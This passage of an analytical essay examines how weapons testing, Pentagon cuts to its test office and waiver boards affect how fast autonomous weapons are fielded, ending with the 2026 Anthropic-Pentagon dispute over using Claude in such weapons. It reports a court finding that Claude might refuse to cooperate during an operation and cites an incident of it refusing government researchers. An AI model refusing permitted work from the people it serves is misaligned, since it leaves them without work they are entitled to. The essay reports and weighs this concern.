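Two weeks of testing may not be long enough to find the dangerous faults. If testers manage 30 flights, they have a 96% chance of seeing a fault that affects one flight in ten, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000. Ukraine can accept that risk when the rare fault only wastes a drone. But Steckler says Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day. If all of them had a fault that sent one flight in 1,000 to the wrong target, it would cause about nine wrongful attacks a day.

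Ukraine does field some autonomy quickly. A guidance module that costs about $300 can keep a drone flying towards a target its pilot has already selected, even if jamming cuts the link. Steckler reports a 2025 CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit therefore needs to launch only one or two drones for one to get through, instead of five to ten. A person still chooses the target here, so these drones are semi-autonomous weapons.

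Steckler writes that no military had adopted fully autonomous drones at scale by August 2026, because people still outperform them and the tolerance for unreliable weapons falls as the stakes rise. Ukraine had removed most of the formal wait for approval but still relied on drone pilots. It trained more than 50,000 in 2025 and was recruiting more. This suggests that, for now, the technology is holding back fully autonomous weapons more than slow official testing is.

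The acceleration argument could still apply here. Soldiers who won't trust a machine until they have seen proof that it works are asking for assurance, even though no regulation requires it. A tool that gave them convincing evidence could bring the machine into use sooner, but only if the machine were good enough for accurate evidence to convince them.

### Testing earlier instead of testing less

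*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), suggests a different way to field weapons faster. It compares Pentagon policies with the practices of companies that get complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, ask users for feedback throughout, and rely on digital twins and digital threads. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular system that engineers update with data from the real one. A digital thread links the system's design, test and service records. It resembles the linked hazard records for robotic vehicles but covers the whole system.

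GAO found some of these practices in the Pentagon's rules for buying software and for urgent purchases. They were largely missing from the rules for major programs and for a faster "middle tier" of purchases, which together account for most spending on weapons. The Pentagon and the services accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations fully and five partly.

| Policies to change | Testers help plan the purchase | Repeated testing with digital models | Continuing feedback from users |
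|---|---|---|---|
| Department-wide testing rules | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Air Force testing rules | Partly agreed | Partly agreed | Partly agreed |
| Army testing rules | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Navy testing rules | Partly agreed | Partly agreed | Refused |
| Department-wide purchasing rules | Agreed | No recommendation | No recommendation |

The Navy rejected a requirement that test plans include an agreement on how to get feedback from users. Instead, it intends to recommend that program managers invite fleet representatives to join their test-planning teams. As of March 2026, all 13 recommendations were still open. The Pentagon expected to revise its department-wide testing rules by the end of 2026 and its purchasing rules by January 2028. The Army and Navy expected to revise their own testing rules by the end of 2027. Weapons now in development may reach troops before the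 new rules take effect.

The case for early testing depends on how much longer a repair takes when engineers find the fault late. Let an early test add *t* months to the schedule and have a chance *q* of exposing a serious fault. If the repair would delay the program by *r* months now and *R* months later, the test saves time on average when:

*q* × (*R* − *r*) > *t*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the test takes two months and that repairing a fault takes one month if the test finds it, or eight months if it is found later. If the test has a 50% chance of finding the fault, it saves an average of 1.5 months. If the chance is 20%, the test adds an average of 0.6 months, though it may still be worth running for safety.

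THAAD fits the argument well, because rushed work led to failures that took five years to fix. An extra six months of more thorough checks at the start would have been worthwhile if they had more than a 12.5% chance of cutting the redesign to one year. The Switchblade fits in a different way. A jamming test might have delayed its first delivery, but if the makers had been able to fix the drone, soldiers would have received one that worked in Ukraine sooner.

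Fire Scout shows that early tests are not enough. The Navy had assessed the MQ-8C two and a half years before its initial operational test ended, yet the aircraft was still found unfit in that later test. Early tests also often take place where it is convenient to run them. In the same annual report that described the MQ-8C's assessment on land, DOT&E worried that a land-only test of a radar-equipped MQ-8B had given too optimistic a picture of an aircraft meant for ships.

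The Navy's Remote Minehunting System, an uncrewed craft that towed a sonar, had the same problem at greater cost. Measurements from shore gave what the Navy later called a false sense of maturity, and the program went to sea too soon. In 2015 the system ran for less than 20 hours between serious failures. The requirement was 75 hours, which officials had already lowered from 150. The Navy cancelled the program in 2016. Testing kept an unreliable system out of service, but earlier and more realistic trials might have done so at lower cost.

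Laboratory tools can mislead developers too. Engineers working on a version of the Hellfire missile fired its warhead from an air gun to check that it could break through a brick-and-block wall. The test setup lacked some of the parts that set off the explosive, so it missed faults that appeared only in flight. DOT&E attributes ten months of delay to the redesign and remaining tests. Relying on the air gun alone would have avoided that delay, but the fielded warhead might not have exploded.

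According to DOT&E, about half of the effectiveness problems newly discovered in the fiscal year 2014 trials could not have been found in developmental tests, because finding them required realistic combat conditions and typical users. This limits *q* in the formula above for any test that engineers run alone, but small trials with real users can raise it. DOT&E notes that such trials revealed many of the faults identified early, and that programs that stopped to fix them entered operational testing later. Whether their systems reached troops sooner depends on how long the same repairs would have taken after a failed final test.

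The most favourable example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that put developers, security staff and computer operators in one team and delivered war-planning software to users within months. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The New Iron Triangle* attributes the speed to building security in from the start, and argues that continuous delivery turned reliability from a bottleneck into an advantage. The organisation campaigns for mandatory certification of military AI, and it does not compare Kessel Run with a similar team that left testing until the end. The new team structure may have contributed as much to the speed as the testing did.

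Kessel Run also had an easier problem than a weapons program. If an update to planning software fails, operators can return to the previous version, and a planner can notice a bad result before anyone acts on it. An autonomous weapon can receive updates in the same way, and automated checks on every change would catch many coding errors before a field trial. But nobody can undo an attack, and automated checks don't replace field trials with the ships, targets and jammers that delayed or defeated the other systems.

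Early testing may speed up adoption in another way. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, argue that cutting tests can slow adoption because commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they don't know. Both are former directors of the test office, which had just lost most of its staff when they wrote, so they had reason to defend its work. There is some evidence of this hesitation. A defence official told Steckler that the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI-based software update during fighting with the Houthis of Yemen in 2024 because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler attributes the delay to a lack of doctrine and training. A better test report could inform both but would not replace them.

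## The Pentagon's cuts to testing and approvals in 2025 and 2026

Officials can also get a weapon into service sooner by dropping a requirement, without better tools or earlier tests. Since May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has cut the staff who oversee weapons tests and given other officials more power and more reason to skip steps. If fielding speeds up as a result, safety tools were not necessary for the speedup, and assurance constrains fielding only while officials enforce it.

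Waivers weaken both arguments by the same factor. Let a test on the critical path take *A* months, let a tool cut that time by a share *s*, and let *w* be the chance that an official waives the test. On average the tool then saves:

months saved = (1 − *w*) × *s* × *A*

A tool that halves a 12-month test saves 6 months if officials never waive the test, an average of 3 months if they waive it half the time, and nothing if they always waive it. If the test would expose a dangerous fault 40% of the time, waiving it half the time cuts that chance to 20%. But the chance of a waiver, *w*, may itself depend on the tool. An official who would waive a 12-month test might accept a two-week one, and the tool would then preserve a check that would otherwise have been skipped.

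### The size of the cut to the test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to drop "any non-statutory or redundant functions". His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), set its staff at 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. The office had to end contractor support within seven days but could ask for some of it back after 60 days. Hegseth expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

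Published estimates of the cut range from about half to more than three-quarters, mainly because they count different people. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the two civilian counts below, which come from GAO. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) attributes the count of 94 to a defence official. The estimate of 100 to 200 departing contractors is from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

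| People counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian posts | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian and military staff, by the official's count | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| The same staff plus departing contractors | 194 to 294 | 45 | 77% to 85% |

Steckler's figure of nearly 74% falls between the two civilian counts. Members of the House and Senate armed services committees also used it in a letter of 12 August 2026 from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The 80% budget cut is easier to reproduce. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the fiscal year 2025 budget at about $388.8 million, and a $300 million cut would be 77% of that. Much of the money had gone to contractors, which explains how the budget could fall further than the staff.

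The office has since regained some people. According to GAO, it had 45 authorised civilian posts by January 2026, 64% fewer than before the order. The cyber team was back to nine of its ten posts, but the land warfare team, the one most likely to deal with armed ground robots, had five of its 19.

### Oversight with fewer people

DOT&E oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 a year later. Before that, the number had stayed between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs left the list because their tests were complete or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per authorised civilian post rose from 2.1 to 3.8.

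These cuts could make fielding faster or slower. Programs that leave the oversight list have one less office to satisfy, but those that stay on it may wait longer because each reviewer has more programs to cover and may not know the subject. Reviewers told GAO that the office now lacked expertise in electronic warfare, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This gap matters particularly for drones, since limited testing had missed the Switchblade's weakness to jamming. The office also lost the whole directorate that handled emerging technologies.

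The remaining staff also have less standing. The former deputy directors had roughly the rank of two-star generals when they dealt with the services' purchasing officials. Hegseth's order removed those posts, and the office gave the deputy roles to more junior reviewers in addition to their existing work. The constraint argument depends on officials acting on bad test results, and junior reviewers will find it harder to get officials to do that.

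Besides removing staff, the cut left reviewers without access to the central store of test data, which a contractor managed, for about two months. Reviewers can reuse old test results, which helps reduce the work needed for later assurance.

GAO concluded that the reductions raise the risk that troops receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the office would have caught before the cuts, but with fewer people looking for such faults, they are less likely to appear in a public report. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes, which fits Hegseth's claim that part of the office's work was redundant.

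### A board that can waive tests

Hegseth went further in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to rapid fielding that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The board can refer other obstacles to higher officials for a quick decision.

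Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which he said the department now treated barriers such as testing as "operational risks".

The under secretary who runs the board is also one of the three officials who must approve a non-exempt fully autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Since August 2025 he has also supervised CDAO, the office that oversees the department's rules on responsible AI. He is therefore responsible for removing obstacles and for judging whether some of them should stay.

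It is unclear whether the board could waive that senior review. Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, not a statute, so the board's authority might cover it. But the directive has its own waiver procedure, under which only the deputy secretary can grant a waiver, and the strategy doesn't mention the directive.

The strategy's policy on commercial AI models has a different effect. Hegseth wants the newest models in users' hands within 30 days of their public release. Because the deadline is fixed, a faster testing tool gives officials more evidence by day 30 but doesn't bring the date forward. If one round of tests takes ten days, testers can complete three rounds, or six with a tool that halves the time. The acceleration argument fails here because the military no longer waits for a set amount of assurance, but the tool is more valuable for safety than before.

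Most of those models will summarise reports or help planners, and fitting one into a weapon would take much longer than 30 days. The strategy also includes projects closer to combat. One covers AI agents for battle management, up to the execution of attacks, and another has elite units experiment with new ways of fighting. Although the strategy treats testing as a blocker, it also funds Ender's Foundry, a project meant to speed up simulation, which testers could use.

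Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast these projects deploy their systems. He also asked for measures of how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. The published strategy contains no request for a count of errors or accidents. A project manager who skips a test will therefore see faster deployment in the next month's figures, but a fault the test would have caught may not appear in any of them.

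### Exercises and combat as tests

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer would lead. Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to prepare it. Marine Corps Times reports that the Pentagon will use realistic exercises and, "when possible, combat" to test autonomous systems and decide which ones to expand. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing, according to MeriTalk.

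This replaces evidence from controlled range trials with evidence from exercises with real units, which can be better as long as someone designs the exercises to find faults. Jammers, decoys and tired operators reveal problems that engineers miss. A command that is free to cut a failing drone might also be stricter than a program office that has spent ten years on it.

Rare mistakes are harder to find this way. If a drone picks the right target in all 200 of its attacks during exercises, by the rule of three its error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15 wrong attacks in every 1,000. Few exercises include farmers, ambulances and people trying to surrender. Combat does, but a unit that has lost contact with its drone may never learn which of them the drone hit.

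The current directive counts sending a prototype to war as fielding, so a non-exempt fully autonomous weapon needs both senior approvals, or a waiver, before its first combat test. Combat results can help officials decide whether to buy the weapon in large numbers, but they come too late to support the first decision to use it on people.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which West and Strasiser set out a timetable for the command. They want it to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027. They planned to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of 2026 and send the president a choice of commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

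Sources disagree about how much the Pentagon can do alone. Vincent, a reporter for DefenseScoop, writes that a new combatant command must be authorised in law. The National Law Review says the president can create one under an existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the Senate would have to confirm the commander and the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation.

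On 1 October the Army's acting secretary told the service to speed up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal year 2028, including combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", which probably means weapons that shoot or launch with less human control. The Army's last robotic combat vehicle had late software and a high price, and similar problems could make the Army miss the date, as could the testing rules.

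### Recording a refusal as a risk

Officials with no formal power to ban a weapon can still hold it back by asking for more evidence or replying slowly. Hegseth's counter-drone order of 5 November 2026 discourages this by requiring senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the joint task force that coordinates counter-drone work. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, the order is a corrected copy of the September guidance that stopped repeat safety reviews. A footnote mentions only changes to the wording about lawyers, so the "risk of inaction" rule was probably in the September version too.

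There is a reasonable case for the rule, because writing down each delay makes its consequences visible. If a weapon hits the wrong aircraft, everyone knows which official approved it. The link is much harder to see when an official asks for another six weeks of tests and a hostile drone gets through in the fifth. The danger is real, since drones have repeatedly flown over American bases without permission.

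The effect on a cautious official depends on whether accidents get the same attention. Let a refusal cost the official *d* in trouble and blame, let an accident cost *a*, and let *p* be the chance of an accident. An official who thinks only of these costs will approve the weapon when:

*p* < *d* / *a*

If an accident is 50 times as bad for the official as a refusal, the official refuses any weapon with more than a 2% chance of an accident. If the new reports make each refusal five times as unpleasant, that limit rises to 10%, even though no tool or other change has made the weapon safer. A record that also showed which refusals had prevented accidents would push the limit back down, but there is little to record about an accident that didn't happen.

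The corrected copy still requires legal reviews, which now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. Hegseth also removed a line saying a deputy general counsel would help coordinate a fielding review. The evidence for these changes is a single leaked document, and the Pentagon had not explained them when Vincent wrote.

Counter-drone guns are also among the most likely fully autonomous weapons in the near future, because they have little time to react and their targets are machines. Many would fall under the directive's exemptions for supervised defensive weapons. For those weapons, most of the remaining checks are the ordinary safety and legal reviews, which Hegseth wants to shorten.

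### The price of a late weapon

"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025. Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon buys something that disappoints, and operational risk is the chance that troops lose because they didn't have what they needed. Steckler, who opposes the cuts to testing, accepts that in a war for national survival, fielding a weapon too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. Ukraine's two-week approvals rest on the same reasoning.

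The size of each risk decides whether a test is worth its delay. Let a test take *t* months and have a chance *q* of finding a fault that would kill *H* people. Let *L* be the number of lives that the weapon would save in each month of use. If engineers can fix the fault without further delay, the test saves lives on average when:

*q* × *H* > *t* × *L*

As a hypothetical example, a three-month test with a 20% chance of finding a fault that would kill 30 people saves six lives on average. In a hard war, where the weapon would save five people a month (*L* = 5), the delay would lose 15 lives, so the army should skip the test. In peacetime, when *L* is close to zero, the army should run it. Under the January strategy, officials are to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war", which in this formula means using the wartime value of *L* regardless of its actual value.

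Reformers can answer that a military has to prepare before the war starts. Steckler finds that factories, training and doctrine take years to change, so a delay in 2026 might still lead to deaths in 2030. That is a strong reason to hurry with factories and training, but a weaker reason to skip a test, because testers can often work while the factory is still being equipped.

Some of the rules the reformers attack seem too slow. An article in War on the Rocks calls the removal of internal barriers to AI long overdue. Permission to run a system on a secure government network can take 12 to 18 months. If the developer updates an AI model every three months, the approved version will be four to six versions old when it arrives. Congress has already legislated that the services should accept each other's permissions, but the article describes this as mostly an aspiration so far. Reusing evidence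 this way would save time without removing a check.

Three former Pentagon test directors have criticised the cuts. CBS News reports that Robert Behler, who led DOT&E in Trump's first term, warned that the office would no longer be able to meet its obligations to Congress. Steckler quotes two others who fear that troops will get "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Past failures support their warnings, though they are obviously attached to their old office. Congress created it in 1983 after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. Steckler also cites the untested body armour that the Army issued in the early 2000s.

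He wants the Pentagon to modernise testing rather than eliminate it, with more money for test ranges and for red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. He also wants clear minimum requirements, so developers know what they have to show. This is close to the acceleration argument, since better tools and clearer rules would shorten the wait before fielding. So far, the Pentagon has done more to reduce the evidence it requires than to make that evidence easier to produce.

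### Ten AI projects and a council that stopped meeting

Assurance can also weaken without a waiver. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI include six tenets from a 2021 memo. Officials have never turned them into binding instructions, so a team can ignore them without permission from the Barrier Removal Board.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, surveyed ten AI projects and found that four had requirements out of line with the tenets. Six of the ten officials also said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, KJZZ reports.

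Listing risks is a good sign in that it shows a team looked for them. The other four projects may be safer, or their teams may have searched less carefully. The survey does not show whether the six teams fixed the risks they found, and ten projects out of 378 reported uses of AI are too few to give a reliable rate for the department.

Seven of the ten posts in the division that should help such teams were vacant, and CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill them during a reorganisation. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council where different parts of the department compare problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that, during the gap,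 they had run into difficulties that more cooperation could have helped with.

The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, so his reforms did not cause all of this. Officials blamed the lapse in meetings on other work, such as writing guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a written charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

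In its 2022 plan, the department argued that responsible AI would speed up adoption, because people hesitate less to use systems they can trust. A version of the acceleration argument is therefore official policy. The understaffed division was responsible for building that trust through tests and monitoring. GAO argued that filling the division's posts would help the department meet its goal of adopting AI more quickly. This is plausible, but GAO did not compare well-staffed projects with badly staffed ones.

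### Duties that remain in law

The Pentagon can remove its own rules, but it needs Congress to remove a statute.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Can the Pentagon drop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E oversight of operational tests for major programs | Statute | No |
| An unclassified version of DOT&E's reports for Congress | Statute | No |
| A budget request large enough for DOT&E's duties | Defence act for fiscal year 2026 | No |
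| Senior review of fully autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Yes, but it must notify Congress |
| DOT&E oversight of fast-track programs | The office's own list | Yes |
| Tenets of responsible AI | A 2021 memo | Yes |

POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that DOT&E must oversee operational tests for programs above certain costs and for others that the secretary or the test director designates. A program to buy cheap drones could fall below the cost thresholds. In February 2026 DOT&E also oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track "middle tier" programs, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more. DOT&E reviewers warned GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests.

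The work that a statute requires can also shrink while the statute stays in force. In their letter, the committee members argue that the Pentagon is not meeting the new budget requirement, and they complain that by 31 July 2026 it had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from its website. The clause they quote requires the office to send Congress an unclassified version but does not mention a website, so the removal may be lawful. But outsiders have lost a main source of evidence on whether testing works, and much of what the public knows about Fire Scout and THAAD came from these reports.

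GAO suggested that Congress consider adding fast-track programs to the office's legal mandate, restoring senior rank to its deputy directors and giving it its own store of test data. Congress had asked the Pentagon to report, within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act becoming law, on how the reorganisation affected testing. The Pentagon had not sent the report by May.

The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would turn some of the autonomy directive's testing procedures into law, so the waiver board could not waive them. Section 917 would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, much like Hegseth's, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Those tests could be faster and more realistic, but the command would be evaluating robots it wants, which would make an independent test office more necessary. In October 2026, only the Senate's version of the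 bill included the section.

### Whether fielding is any faster

Nobody has published figures that compare the time from contract to first unit before and after these changes. The LUCAS drone reached combat in under a year, but Steckler credits its small manufacturer and simple design. The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist, and the November order is too recent to judge.

The January strategy called for its seven leading projects to give their first demonstrations to users within six months, by 9 July 2026. According to War on the Rocks, the department missed that deadline and has made no statement about the projects' progress. Some projects may have held demonstrations in secret. The monthly reports on deployment speed that Hegseth ordered would show whether they did, but the Pentagon has not released them.

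If the account is right, the waiver board had not removed whatever was delaying the projects. War on the Rocks attributes the delays to shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and testing capacity. A new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance, and the Pentagon's own computing centres need 6 to 18 months for accreditation. Waiving a six-month test saves no time if the project would spend those six months waiting for engineers cleared to see the data.

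## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over reliability

Officials cannot waive a condition that a supplier insists on writing into its contract, as they can their own tests. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over such a condition. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the model's unreliability as one reason.

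### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

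The court found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the contract's ban, because the company can't see what the military asks Claude to do and can't alter or switch off a model after delivery. If a unit had connected Claude to a gun, it would have broken the contract, but Anthropic could not have stopped it.

The ban also did not cover most military targeting. War on the Rocks reports that in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US Central Command used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets. If the Pentagon is right that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, this use was within Anthropic's terms.

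Amodei explained the refusal publicly on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but accepted that the country might one day need such weapons. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

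In an interview dated 28 February, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said Anthropic had proposed building prototypes in a sandbox, a closed test setting, but the department "weren't interested" unless it could do whatever it wanted from the beginning. He feared that a weapon might shoot a civilian or its own side's troops.

### The department's reply

On the day of Amodei's statement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the department wanted "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* reports that he asked only for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that he wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions.

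Parnell's denial does not cover all fully autonomous weapons. An officer who sends a drone to hunt for tanks is involved in its use, even though the drone is fully autonomous under Directive 3000.09. Anthropic's own definition, weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", leaves similar doubt about whether such a drone counts. A promise to stay within the law would not have ruled out such weapons either, because the directive permits them after review.

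Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the board that can waive tests, gave a fuller reply on a podcast in March. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two of his examples. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may not be able to make out the target. In the other, a laser shoots down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep. Michael said that Anthropic had offered an exception for each case he raised, but that he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

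His complaint about exceptions is reasonable. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Nobody could make that call during a 90-second attack. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks, and the California court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

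Michael's examples are also among the easiest cases for autonomy, because the targets are machines and few civilians are likely to be near them. The Patriot could already fire at missiles automatically in 2003, without a language model. Neither example addresses Amodei's worry about a weapon that has to tell a soldier from a civilian.

Michael said the military was developing procedures that would allow more or less autonomy depending on the risk. A contract could have done the same by allowing defence against missiles and drones but excluding weapons that select people. The two sides may have been close to such a contract. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk to national security, Michael emailed Amodei, "we are very close here".

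### The ban on Anthropic and its replacements

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from military contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic said the department's latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on autonomous weapons (ClickOrlando, 2026). The company let the deadline pass, and Hegseth announced the designation that day.

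Anthropic sued in two courts, under two different laws. On 27 August a California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling under the other law, upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defence contracts. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

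On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

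Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets, but the appeals court did consider the risk that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department feared such a refusal could cause deaths, and that the court found this fear reasonable. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one government agency. The California court described what seems to be the same incident and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

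A weapon that refuses to fire can get soldiers killed, and so can one that hits the wrong target. The Pentagon's fear is therefore another reason to keep Claude out of weapons until someone has tested it for both faults. The Pentagon could buy a model that never refuses, but that would remove a possible check on unlawful orders.

The refusal has probably not delayed any fully autonomous weapon. Michael said Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the department's terms, and on 1 May the Pentagon went from one to eight companies cleared to supply AI models to its most secret networks. In June the White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an end to contracts with companies that limit what the department may do with their technology. As far as Amodei knew, nobody had yet run into Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons. He said officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six to 12 months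 or longer, but they were talking about everything the military did with Claude.

Large models are also a poor fit for small drones. Steckler reports that models capable of reasoning decide far too slowly for battle when they run on a drone's hardware. Even the best object detectors that fit on such devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Claude could more plausibly direct a group of drones from a distant computer, but that would depend on a radio link, which jammers try to cut.

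### Objections that research can answer

Amodei's objection about reliability no longer applies if the models become reliable enough. He offered research meant to make them so, which could also have brought fully autonomous weapons closer. Anthropic was in effect making both arguments in this debate, because it kept a system it considered unready out of weapons but also offered research that would have sped up the work of making that system ready.

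Someone who objects in principle to letting a machine decide to kill a person will still object after 3,000 trials without a mistake.

Anthropic's public objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly one that would lapse once the weapons were reliable enough. Amodei told his interviewer that the company was not "categorically against" them. But he also listed, among principles fundamental to Americans, the right of officers to make decisions about war without turning them over completely to a machine, and the company said that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The last two remarks sound like objections in principle, but they are hard to reconcile with the company's offer to help develop the weapons.

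Amodei had a separate objection about oversight. He imagined one person or a small group controlling 10 million drones, and asked "who is holding the button and who can say no". Human soldiers can refuse an order or use common sense. More reliable drones would make this problem worse, because they would carry out a bad order more effectively. Meeting the objection requires rules about who may command such a force and who may stop it, and engineers cannot supply those rules.

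Some staff at rival companies took Anthropic's side. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected to the lack of a human decision and to the haste, and better test scores would address neither. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's case.

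Among campaigners, Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated its long-standing warning that autonomous weapons could put civilians in grave danger. Evidence of how the weapons perform could in theory confirm or refute this prediction. Other organisations have warned that military AI dehumanises the people it is used against, an objection that applies however accurate the weapons are.

Even the reliability objection would not go away all at once. The California court explains that a new Claude model completely replaces the old one, and War on the Rocks says leading models change every few months. A model might be out of date before testers finished the 3,000 trials in the earlier calculation. The military could keep using the tested version, since a deployed model does not change by itself, but enemies would then have more time to learn the model's weaknesses.

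### Can the models become reliable enough?

Steckler thinks that many of the technical limits on autonomous drones "may evaporate" if companies and governments keep investing in research, and he points to steady improvement in the computers that drones can carry. But he gives reasons for doubt. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars will operate, and nothing similar exists for unfamiliar battlefields. Fixing one fault can also create another. When researchers trained self-driving cars on data from crashes, the cars learned to swerve so hard that they crashed more often. Enemies will also try to fool the software, just as US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

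Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, draws more cautious lessons from self-driving cars. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) divides their 2023 crashes in California into four types. The weapon faults in the last column of this table are invented for comparison.

| Cause of the crash | Share | Example | A similar fault in a weapon |
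|---|---|---|---|
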